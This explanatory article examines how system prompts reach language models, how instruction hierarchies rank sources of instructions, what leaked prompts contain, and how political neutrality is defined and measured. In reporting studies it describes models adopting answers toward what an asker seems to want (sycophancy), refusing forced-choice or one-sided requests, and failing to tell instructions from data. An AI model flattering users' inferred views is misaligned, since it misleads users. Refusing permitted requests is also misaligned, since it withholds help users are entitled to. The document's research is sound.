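# Limits of system prompts for specifying the values and neutrality of language models

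## What a system prompt is and what it contains

A system prompt is a standing text that a large language model receives before a user's first message. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues; ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to hold conversations. Users rarely see the system prompt. It commonly gives the model a name and today's date, lists the tools the model can call, prescribes a format for answers and adds rules of conduct, some of which concern values. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps encourages the model to discuss topics factually and objectively. Companies often ask for political neutrality in a sentence or paragraph of the prompt.

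Whether a few sentences can specify a model's values and neutrality matters to whoever writes the system prompt and to anyone who has to judge the result. The answer depends first on how the text reaches the model.

### How the prompt reaches the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Its only input is a single sequence of tokens, so anything meant to influence an answer has to be in that sequence. OpenAI documents one layout for this sequence, the *harmony response format*, which its gpt-oss models use. Special tokens mark the start and end of each message, and the start token is followed by a role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool.

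In one of the guide's examples, a system message states the date and how much reasoning the model should do. A developer message contains the instruction "Always respond in riddles" and describes a function that looks up the weather. The user then asks about the weather in Tokyo. The model writes a call to the function, and the application runs it and appends the result (20 degrees, sunny) to the sequence as a tool message. Finally, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model predicts how the sequence continues, one token at a time, whether the result is a riddle or a plain forecast. Applications add web pages and documents fetched during a conversation to the sequence in the same way as the weather result.

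The model keeps nothing between requests, so when the user asks a second question, the application sends the earlier exchange again with the new question at the end. A system prompt affects the tenth answer only because the application has put it at the top of the tenth request.

A system prompt changes the text the model predicts from, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine which continuations are likely. If the system prompt is removed, the model goes back to its default answer. Any answer therefore depends on both the text the model is given and the weights it acquired in training.

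The effect of a line in a system prompt depends on what the model would do without it. According to OpenAI's guidance, GPT-6 Astra tends towards detailed, heavily formatted answers. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, is brief by default. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI now suggests that companies revisit lines such as "be concise" when they move a system prompt from an older model to the new one. A line that usefully shortened the older model's answers may be unnecessary with the new one, or may shorten them too much. There is no obvious reason why "be balanced" would be different.

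### Who writes it, and whose instruction counts

Two kinds of company write system prompts. The developer trains the model and usually runs a chatbot of its own, for which it writes the prompt. The deployer builds a service on somebody else's model, say a bank's help desk or a newspaper's question box, and writes a prompt for that. (OpenAI's documents call deployers "developers", which is why the riddle instruction above sat in a developer message. In the harmony format the "system" message holds little more than the model's identity, dates and technical settings, and the text that most people call the system prompt goes one level down.)

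A system prompt can combine text from the model's developer and its deployer. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which the developer writes base instructions, the deployer adds its own, and the user's message comes last. In the paper's example, the developer tells the model to be a helpful assistant, the deployer tells it to suggest healthy recipes, and the user, who sees neither instruction, asks what to cook. Each party usually sees only the part it wrote, so there may be no one in the chain who is well placed to know the whole instruction.

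The stack differs between products, however. Anthropic says that updates to the prompt in its apps do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. A newspaper that builds on Claude through the API therefore cannot count on a line about objectivity that Anthropic wrote for its own app, and would need to write its own if it wants one.

When one sequence contains text from several authors, their instructions will sometimes conflict. An instruction hierarchy usually settles these conflicts by ranking some sources above others. In the harmony format, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A deployer's instruction should override a user's, and text in a fetched web page should not override instructions from any other source.

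A language model has no separate channel for commands, so nothing guarantees that it will follow the intended order of priority among instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict. It contrasted language models with operating systems, which give full privileges only to certain code. Models at the time treated every instruction as if it had full privileges, whoever had written it. The paper applied this training to GPT-3.5, using three levels of privilege and synthetic examples of conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis. It repeats the common view that language models lack any mechanism for telling instructions from data or for enforcing a priority among instructions, and proposes a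 new training method with five levels.

The comparison with operating systems is therefore imperfect, because a processor blocks a forbidden command, while lower-ranked text in a language model's input still influences the prediction. Training only makes the model more likely to follow the higher-ranked text when the two conflict. The hierarchy is a convention the model has learned from examples, and it can fail in cases unlike those examples. Tests are needed to measure how often it fails.

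A model's answer can depend on whether information is in the system prompt or the user's message, even when the two don't conflict. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models descriptions of 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. Across all six, the models' portrayals of the groups showed more bias when the descriptions were in the system prompt.

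OpenAI sets out its own hierarchy, the chain of command, in the Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, binds everyone. Nearly everything else is a default that deployers and users can override. The model may depart from defaults on style, such as tone, in response to a hint, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on an explicit instruction. The edition of 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values but kept the chain of command, which the blogger thezvi judged fundamentally unchanged after comparing the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that under the new edition, deployers and users may still openly ask for a particular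 viewpoint, but the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks the person would like to hear.

Objectivity is the default in OpenAI's scheme, but a deployer can ask for a partisan assistant. OpenAI holds itself to a stricter standard and has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not fully behave as the document describes, and the reasons it gives apply to any trained rule. Training lags behind revisions of the text and sometimes teaches the opposite of what the company intended. It cannot cover every situation that arises in use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in new situations.

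### What real prompts contain

Most system prompts, read in full, look quite different from statements of a company's values, though public discussion tends to treat them that way and leaked prompts make news for the occasional sentence about politics or refusals. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examined 407 prompts from 62 vendors, gathered from four public collections. A simple program split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and assigned each block to one category based on its vocabulary.

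| What the text concerns | Share of classified words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters, including copyright | 2.1% |
| Guarding against instructions hidden in outside text | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

The most emphatic language follows the same pattern. Patsakis and colleagues counted 4,725 lines with words such as NEVER, CRITICAL or MUST NOT. Of these, 639 concerned tool use, 478 the safe editing of files and code, and 56 harmful content. Election and political terms appeared 1,048 times in the whole collection, about a third as often as copyright terms.

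The table has no "values" category, so it can't show exactly how much of the text is about what the model should value. A sentence asking for balance on political topics might count as safety policy, persona or style. The program assigned each block entirely to its dominant subject, so it would have counted that sentence under tools if it appeared in a paragraph about citing search results. The combined share for safety and persona, 8.3% of the words, is probably the closest estimate the table gives.

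The average also hides a difference between products. In the researchers' manual labeling, every prompt for a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software largely on its own) was purely operational, while 152 of the 155 prompts for chat assistants took a stance of either caution or truth-seeking. One person assigned the labels, so the exact count deserves little weight, but it is unsurprising that value instructions are concentrated in the prompts of general chatbots, where people ask about politics.

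The 58% share for tools is a rough estimate. The researchers checked 48 blocks, six from each category, and found that the program had placed 35 correctly, including four of the six for tools and four of the six for safety policy. This check also relied on keywords, not on independent human readers. If a third of all the text in the tool category belonged elsewhere, the tool share would fall to about 39%. Even if all the misplaced text were about safety, the safety share would rise only to about 25%. Tools would still have the largest share under this fairly pessimistic assumption, but six blocks per category is a small sample, and the decimals in the table are not meaningful.

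A more awkward problem is that all but 31 of the 407 files (370 without duplicates) are leaks or reconstructions, and nobody outside the companies can say whether they are complete, accurate or correctly dated. Anthropic published the other 31 itself, which allows a partial check. For five Claude models, the researchers could compare the official prompt with a leaked one. In four of the five pairs, 76% to 94% of the official prompt's five-word sequences also appeared in the leaked file, which supports the leaks' accuracy. In the fifth pair, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 38% did.

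The five comparisons also show how much a published prompt can leave out. The official versions average 3,080 words, and the leaked versions 20,215. Safety policy makes up 34.5% of the official text and 8.9% of the leaked text, while tools and protocols make up 17.1% and 57.2%. The leaked prompts still contain more safety text, around 1,800 words compared with 1,100. Its share is smaller because they also contain some 11,000 words about tools and protocols, so the percentages need not mean that a company is showing the public its principles and hiding the rest.

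Anthropic's documentation suggests why the leaked prompts are longer. For current models, the company publishes only one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search switched off. A leaked prompt from a chat with tools switched on would naturally be longer. All five pairs come from one company, so they cannot show whether other vendors' leaked prompts are also longer than their published ones.

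An instruction that specifies values will be a few lines in a long prompt. A 50-word paragraph on political balance would make up about 0.25 per cent of a prompt as long as the leaked Claude ones. Patsakis and colleagues point out that a single sentence can still carry decisive policy weight. They studied only the texts of prompts, so their counts don't show how any line affects a model's answers. Rules about length, format, sources or tone can also affect a political answer without mentioning politics.

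### Why companies use prompts for values anyway

Developers use system prompts partly because they are quick to change. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, a change its *Model release notes* list as a "Personality System Prompt Update". OpenAI revised the prompt and left the model itself unchanged. Changing the model's trained habits would have required further training and new checks for side effects. A prompt is also easy to write and undo, and it is the only tool many deployers have, because a company that uses a model through an API may be unable to train it.

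The other attraction of a system prompt is that people can read it. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024, and ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports that the company hoped to help outside programmers and the general public better understand how its models work. A reader who objects to a sentence in a published prompt can quote it and propose another, which isn't possible with a model's weights, even when a company releases them.

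## Defining neutrality so that it can be tested

Anyone can quote the line "be neutral on political topics" from a published system prompt, but the line doesn't settle whether a given answer obeys it. People mean several different things by a neutral answer. Suppose a user asks whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. A tester could require any of the following:

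- Equal treatment: the model helps supporters and opponents of the rise equally well.
- No stated opinion: the model doesn't say whether it favours the rise.
- Balance of viewpoints: the answer sets out the case for each side.
- Fidelity to evidence: the answer reports what research has found about wages and jobs, whichever side that helps.
- Approval by opposed groups: supporters and opponents both accept it as a good answer.

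These requirements conflict in ordinary cases. A model that refuses to discuss the question with anyone states no opinion and treats both sides equally, but its refusals contain no viewpoints to balance, and neither side is likely to approve of them. If an opponent of the rise asks for a one-sided speech, equal treatment means writing it, provided the model would also write one in favour. A rule that every answer must balance viewpoints would require the speech to include the supporters' case as well. Where research clearly settles a factual claim, giving the contrary claim equal space misleads the user.

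The choice of definition can reverse the ranking of two models. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, turned articles of the UN Declaration of Human Rights into 48 opinion questions and decided in advance that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so in 64.6% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several viewpoints in 68.8% and avoided the question in another 16.7%. A tester looking for balance would have preferred Claude. (GPT-4o also sorted the answers into categories, its own among them, and a small human check found 75% agreement, so the figures are rough.)

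One way to make neutrality testable is to set a different standard for each kind of request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an evaluation with separate standards for factual questions, requests to argue a position, loaded questions that contain a false premise or an insult, questions about what someone should do, and open-ended questions. Each standard consists of named rules with examples of answers that pass and fail. Testers can check an answer against rules like these, which they can't do with the word "neutral" alone. The evaluation covers only the American left and right, and its designers don't claim that their definitions are the best ones.

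### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no system can fully achieve it. Part of the argument comes from political philosophy. A commitment to neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, and so puts those values ahead of others. Moderate views aren't neutral either, because they are also political positions. Staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. It would also be impossible to confirm that a system was neutral, because its effects on politics are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hard to establish.

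People write a language model's training text and rate its answers, and their leanings can pass into the model. The model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so it could be neutral on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer.

The lack of a neutral midpoint is a serious problem for a model that takes positions, but a much smaller one for a model that only has to help both sides equally well. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes how the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. Rawls thought that the three could not all hold together and that neutrality of effect was impossible. Someone who writes a system prompt can prescribe a procedure and state an aim, but can't control the effect on an election.

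Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth pursuing. They adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Users may be confused, or read a fact as an endorsement |
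| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Answers get long, and someone has to decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | A label tells the user that the answer is biased | The answer can still influence the user |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same treatment | The model can't adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own bias | Users hear fewer opposing views |
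| System transparency | The company documents the model's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different biases | Users must know what those biases are |

Uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other. In the paper's notation, M(x | K) is the system's answer to request x given information K about the user. Uniform neutrality requires M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L) for different K and L. For example, an answer about where to register to vote shouldn't depend on whether the user lives in a liberal or a conservative state. Reflective neutrality gives the model the same bias as the user. A company could call either design neutral, but a model built for one would fail a test for the other.

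### Comparing answers to opposed requests

Equal treatment is comparatively easy to test, because a tester can send a pair of requests and compare the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, evaluations of evidence and direct questions about what the model would support.

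Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main analysis, grades the answers on three criteria. Even-handedness requires both answers to be helpful and to match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The grader also checks whether each answer acknowledges the other side through caveats or counterarguments (opposing perspectives) and whether the model declined the request (refusal).

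| Model (November 2025) | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic supplied system prompts where they were publicly available, and warns that a system prompt can appreciably change even-handedness. Gemini and GPT-5 ran without system prompts, while Claude ran with Anthropic's instructions on political balance. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 therefore can't show which company trained the more even-handed model.

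Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of answers and Llama 4 in 31%. A higher figure isn't clearly better, since a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want a rebuttal in it. Refusals were rare, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

The results depend on the grader, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But graders can agree because they share a slant, or by chance when most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

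The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one only remarked that the issue was complex, or when both helped but one was noticeably better argued, while Claude failed such pairs. The graders had the same written definition of even-handedness but applied it differently, so a stable score also requires a rule for these cases.

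### Scoring answers to slanted questions

Comparing two answers can miss a fault that both share. If a model amplified the anger of partisans on both sides, its answers would match well. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades each answer separately. The test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version calls migration an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

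A grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for bias of five kinds, which OpenAI calls axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- escalating the stance in the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing without a valid reason

Uneven coverage counts as bias only if several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for just one, so a persuasive essay written on request is acceptable.

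The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the company reports that bias was about 30% lower in the GPT-5 models. Its models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. The bias mostly took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or escalation.

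Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. The scale can show that one model version is less biased than another under these rules, but no score on it marks an answer as unbiased. OpenAI gives the grader's instructions only in simplified form, so the test is hard for outsiders to repeat. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because politically slanted questions are rare among ChatGPT prompts, this figure is weak evidence of how often the answers to them are biased.

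### Separating tone from helpfulness

Some slants show only when a reader compares two answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this covert political bias. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a broad critique of Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam, and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements instead. Either answer might seem defensible on its own.

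The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, drew up 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They put each pair into five request templates, using each template with the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", to make 1,000 paired queries. For example, one template is a request for the model to argue that the subject is good.

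The researchers score the answers on two measures. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge model reads both answers together and checks for 38 slanting techniques, such as hedging one side's facts more heavily or using harsher verbs for its claims. It gives the pair 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, a judge reads each answer alone and gives it 0 for unhelpful, 1 for partially helpful or 2 for helpful. The researchers average each set of scores and convert the result to a percentage, where higher is better.

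Phan and colleagues use two measures because each has an easy shortcut. A model that hedges everything can sound balanced while helping nobody, and a model that adopts whatever slant the request invites can be very helpful while slanting every answer. Among the current models in their main comparison, Sentiment Consistency ranged from 25.2% for Grok 4.3 to 47.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Helpfulness Consistency ranged from 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 87.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. (A neutrality instruction can raise one score and lower the other, which a later section takes up.)

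Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency measures the average level of help, not the gap between the two sides. Its results can therefore differ from those of Anthropic's even-handedness measure. In an example with invented scores, one user asks a model to argue that gun control is right, and another asks it to argue that Second Amendment rights are right. The model makes each case but spends half of each answer on objections. The answers match in depth and evidence, so Anthropic's grader should pass the pair. The helpfulness judge lowers each answer's score to 1 for substantial hedging, which gives (1 + 1) / 4, or 50%.

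Now suppose the model writes a forceful, well-evidenced case for gun control and refuses the other request. Anthropic's grader should fail this pair. The helpfulness judge scores the two responses 2 and 0, so the result is again (2 + 0) / 4, or 50%.

| Invented answers | Even-handedness | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides get a heavily hedged case | Pass | 50% |
| One side gets a strong case, the other a refusal | Fail | 50% |

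Sentiment Consistency would distinguish the two cases, so readers need to see both of the Center's scores rather than an average, which can hide the problem they are looking for.

The choice of judge also affects how models rank. Phan and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same under four different judges, but this is true only of the top and bottom places. A small model they had trained for consistency always came first, and the same model without that training always came last, but the order in between changed with the judge. Among the six frontier models in that check, GPT-5.5 came third for Sentiment Consistency when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and last when Gemini 3.1 Pro was.

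Researchers also have to decide which subjects are counterparts. The list pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism, and Karl Marx with Adam Smith. A model that defended systemic racism less warmly than rugged individualism would lose points for asymmetry, though few people of any party would object to the difference. A model's score on such pairs therefore depends partly on which pairs the researchers chose.

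### Asking people on both sides

All of these tests use language models as graders. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the judgement to people who disagree about the issue. It defines a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from the opposed groups while keeping it balanced between them.

Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the average approval, from 0 to 1, that two sides give to answer y to question x. An answer belongs to the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer y\* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

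y\* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Choosing only from answers on the frontier prevents an answer that both sides dislike equally from winning. In an invented example, a refusal scores 0.30 with both sides, a balanced answer scores 0.70 and 0.66, and a partisan answer scores 0.80 and 0.40. The refusal has the smallest gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the balanced answer. The other two answers are on the frontier, and the balanced one wins because its gap is 0.04, compared with 0.40 for the partisan one.

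For their experiment, Stray and colleagues chose 20 American disputes that turn mainly on values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They adapted ten questions on each from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. Five models gave their default answers to every question. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a sentence on the trade-offs. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions, then read four answers each without knowing where they came from. They rated each one on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings in total.

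| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Most neutral answer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
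| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

On average, people approved of the balanced answer nearly as much as of an answer that argued their own side's case. Approval was about 0.06 lower on each side, on a scale where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a single assistant for everybody, though the approval was fairly lukewarm. Some issues were also harder than the averages suggest. Conservatives' approval dropped by 26% on abortion when the answer included the other side, and one participant objected to the balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the question had no second side worth considering.

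A small average gap in approval doesn't establish neutrality. The two sides approved of Grok's default answers almost equally overall, but Grok leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation, and its answers reached the frontier on only 5% of issues. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24,717 Swedish-language writing tasks each before Sweden's 2026 election. They found no clear preference for any party, but the models' stances varied by issue and task. A tester who reports only one left–right score would miss these slants.

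Approval from both sides doesn't guarantee that an answer is accurate, because both could like an answer that contains the same mistake. Stray and colleagues expect that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards the facts, but they haven't yet tested this.

### How an even-handed model can still lean

Most requests in Anthropic's Paired Prompts test assign the model a position, and the grader compares how well the model argues each one. A model can write equally strong essays for and against a carbon tax and still choose the tax whenever it is forced to pick, without affecting its essay scores. Only one of the nine task types asks for the model's own opinion, and a model could pass those questions by politely declining to take a side in either version.

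Phan and colleagues measured both properties. They reran Anthropic's even-handedness test on newer models, and also asked models to choose between pairs of American policy proposals from a list of 136. They used these choices to place each model on a scale alongside American politicians, with Democrats at the negative end and Republicans at the positive end.

| | Even-handedness | Position on the policy scale |
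|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | +3.0 |
| Joe Biden | | −9.4 |
| Mitt Romney | | +9.5 |

GPT-5.5 gave opposed requests similar help nine times out of ten, and its policy choices put it close to Biden. Grok 4.3 was nearest to the middle of the scale but by far the least even-handed. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship between the two tests, but they show that a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

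The positions are less certain than their decimal places imply, because another language model, Llama 3.3, simulated the politicians' choices, and zero on the scale depends on which politicians the researchers included. The researchers also told models to reply with only A or B. Claude sometimes refused anyway, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so often that the researchers left it out. A model that declines to take sides in ordinary use might never show the leaning that a forced choice brings out. A writer who wants a model to give equal help and state no opinion should put both requirements in the instruction and test them separately.

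### Why a plain questionnaire isn't a neutral baseline

Forced choices have another problem, which affects many earlier studies. Researchers commonly give a model a political questionnaire without saying who is asking, and treat the answers as the model's own position. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) describes tests run in April 2026 that kept the questions fixed and changed only what the asker said about themselves. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what a user seems to believe or want.

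The researchers gave six models three sets of questions: the 62 items of the Political Compass Test, 25 items from a Pew Research Center typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. The survey questions came with Democrats' and Republicans' answers, so the researchers could calculate which party's distribution of answers a model was closer to. None of the models had a system prompt. With no information about the asker, all six leaned left on all three sets.

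The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties and opened some requests with a sentence in which the asker wanted the model's view "as a conservative Republican" or "as a progressive Democrat".

| Who is asking | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

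The conservative sentence cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and moved all six models past the midpoint. The progressive sentence had much less effect. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured how far the distribution of answers moved, and the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. Some of the difference could arise because the answers started near the left end and had less room to move that way.

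Their explanation is that models infer a particular kind of asker even from a bare questionnaire. When the researchers asked models to describe the person behind such a question, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models said 75% of the time that an unspecified asker wanted the answer favoured by Democrats, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive and 19% for a conservative. Adding a sentence introducing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI changed the answers very little, which fits with models already answering as if to an auditor.

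A model could also take "as a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift, but argue that it can't explain why models predict that the asker wants Democratic answers when nobody has mentioned a party. Those predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model's account of what an asker wants may not reflect what produced its answer, and may just repeat the answer it was going to give.

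The experiment also doesn't show that the left lean is an artefact of auditing, because the lean persisted when askers gave no hint of their politics. On the same 30 questions, introducing the asker as a student doing civics homework made almost no difference. Introducing them as an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers to the right by only 0.035 and 0.032, on a measure where the conservative Republican produced a shift of 0.47. The lean largely disappeared or reversed when askers said they were conservative.

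Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors vary the asker's stated identity and report how much the score changes. Someone testing a neutrality instruction would need to do this with and without the system prompt. If the test never stated who was asking, an instruction that made the model less responsive to the asker's identity could look useless.

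## Writing the instruction and predicting how far it moves answers

In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, a single sentence about who was asking moved models' survey answers a long way. A system prompt can do more, because it can tell the model what to think or whom to imitate. Researchers have mostly studied this with persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a certain kind of person. Few services would deploy personas as extreme as those in these experiments, but the results are a useful guide to how far and where a steering instruction can push answers.

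### How much a persona can change

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) replaced the system prompts of seven commercial models with descriptions of political personas. The 12 personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian), each at three intensities. Each description was 70 to 250 words long and addressed the model directly, with phrases such as "You believe".

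The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered a 70-item political questionnaire ten times under each persona and ten times without one. They had to pick one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers converted the 63,700 answers into positions on scales from 0 to 100. The two main scales covered the economy (from left to market) and society (from progress to tradition).

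To compare the influence of persona and model, the researchers used η² (eta squared), the share of the total variation in positions that a factor accounts for:

η² = variation between the factor's group averages / total variation

The persona accounted for 88% of the variation on the economic scale and 93% on the society scale. The choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. Most of the rest, 8% and 5%, came from models responding differently to the same persona.

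*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) overstates this result by citing it as showing that the persona, not the model, determines the answer. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing personas from across the political range guaranteed that the persona would account for a large share of the variation. They also mention an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, the choice of model accounted for over 90% of the variation. Both results can be right, because each share depends on what the researchers varied. In Bućan and colleagues' study, the low share for models is more informative than the high share for personas, since a model that resisted the personas would have raised the models' share.

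The distances are more useful than the shares to someone writing a prompt. The 12 personas moved the models an average of between 24 points (DeepSeek-Chat v3.1) and 33 points (Kimi K2) from their default positions, measured across both scales together. Claude moved 29 and GPT-5 moved 31. The content of the prompt mattered far more than its length. A 228-word persona with no political content moved DeepSeek by 4 points, compared with 38 for the four most extreme personas.

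Stronger wording didn't always move answers further. On the economic scale, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers under the radical left persona than under the middle-strength left persona. The models may have been trained to resist extreme positions, or the questionnaire may have had little room left to register a difference. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Making a model choose one label probably exaggerates how far its answers move, because it can't qualify its answer as it could in a conversation. The models chose the neutral label 38% of the time without a persona and 2% of the time under the radical left persona. To check whether the format was suppressing refusals, the researchers explicitly allowed DeepSeek to refuse under three extreme personas. It refused 5 of 420 items, but they didn't repeat this check on the other six models.

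### Why answers move further right than left

In the same experiment, the hardline economic-right persona moved models by 52 points on average, and the radical economic-left persona moved them by 38. Six of the seven models started on the left side of the economic scale, so they had more room to move right. For example, a model that starts at 65 on a scale from 0 (furthest right) to 100 (furthest left) can move at most 35 points left but 65 points right. The larger shift doesn't mean the models followed the right persona more closely, since they finished 11 points from its target and 8 points from the left persona's.

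Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance in seven open models, whose weights anyone can download. They had the models answer the 62-item Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 briefly described personas, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. They then added either "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to every description and measured how far the answers moved. The test has an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to +10. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right on the economic scale and towards authority on the social scale.

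| Model | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.8 | −2.4 | +5.6 | +6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | +7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −1.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.8 | −0.4 | +1.6 | +1.4 |

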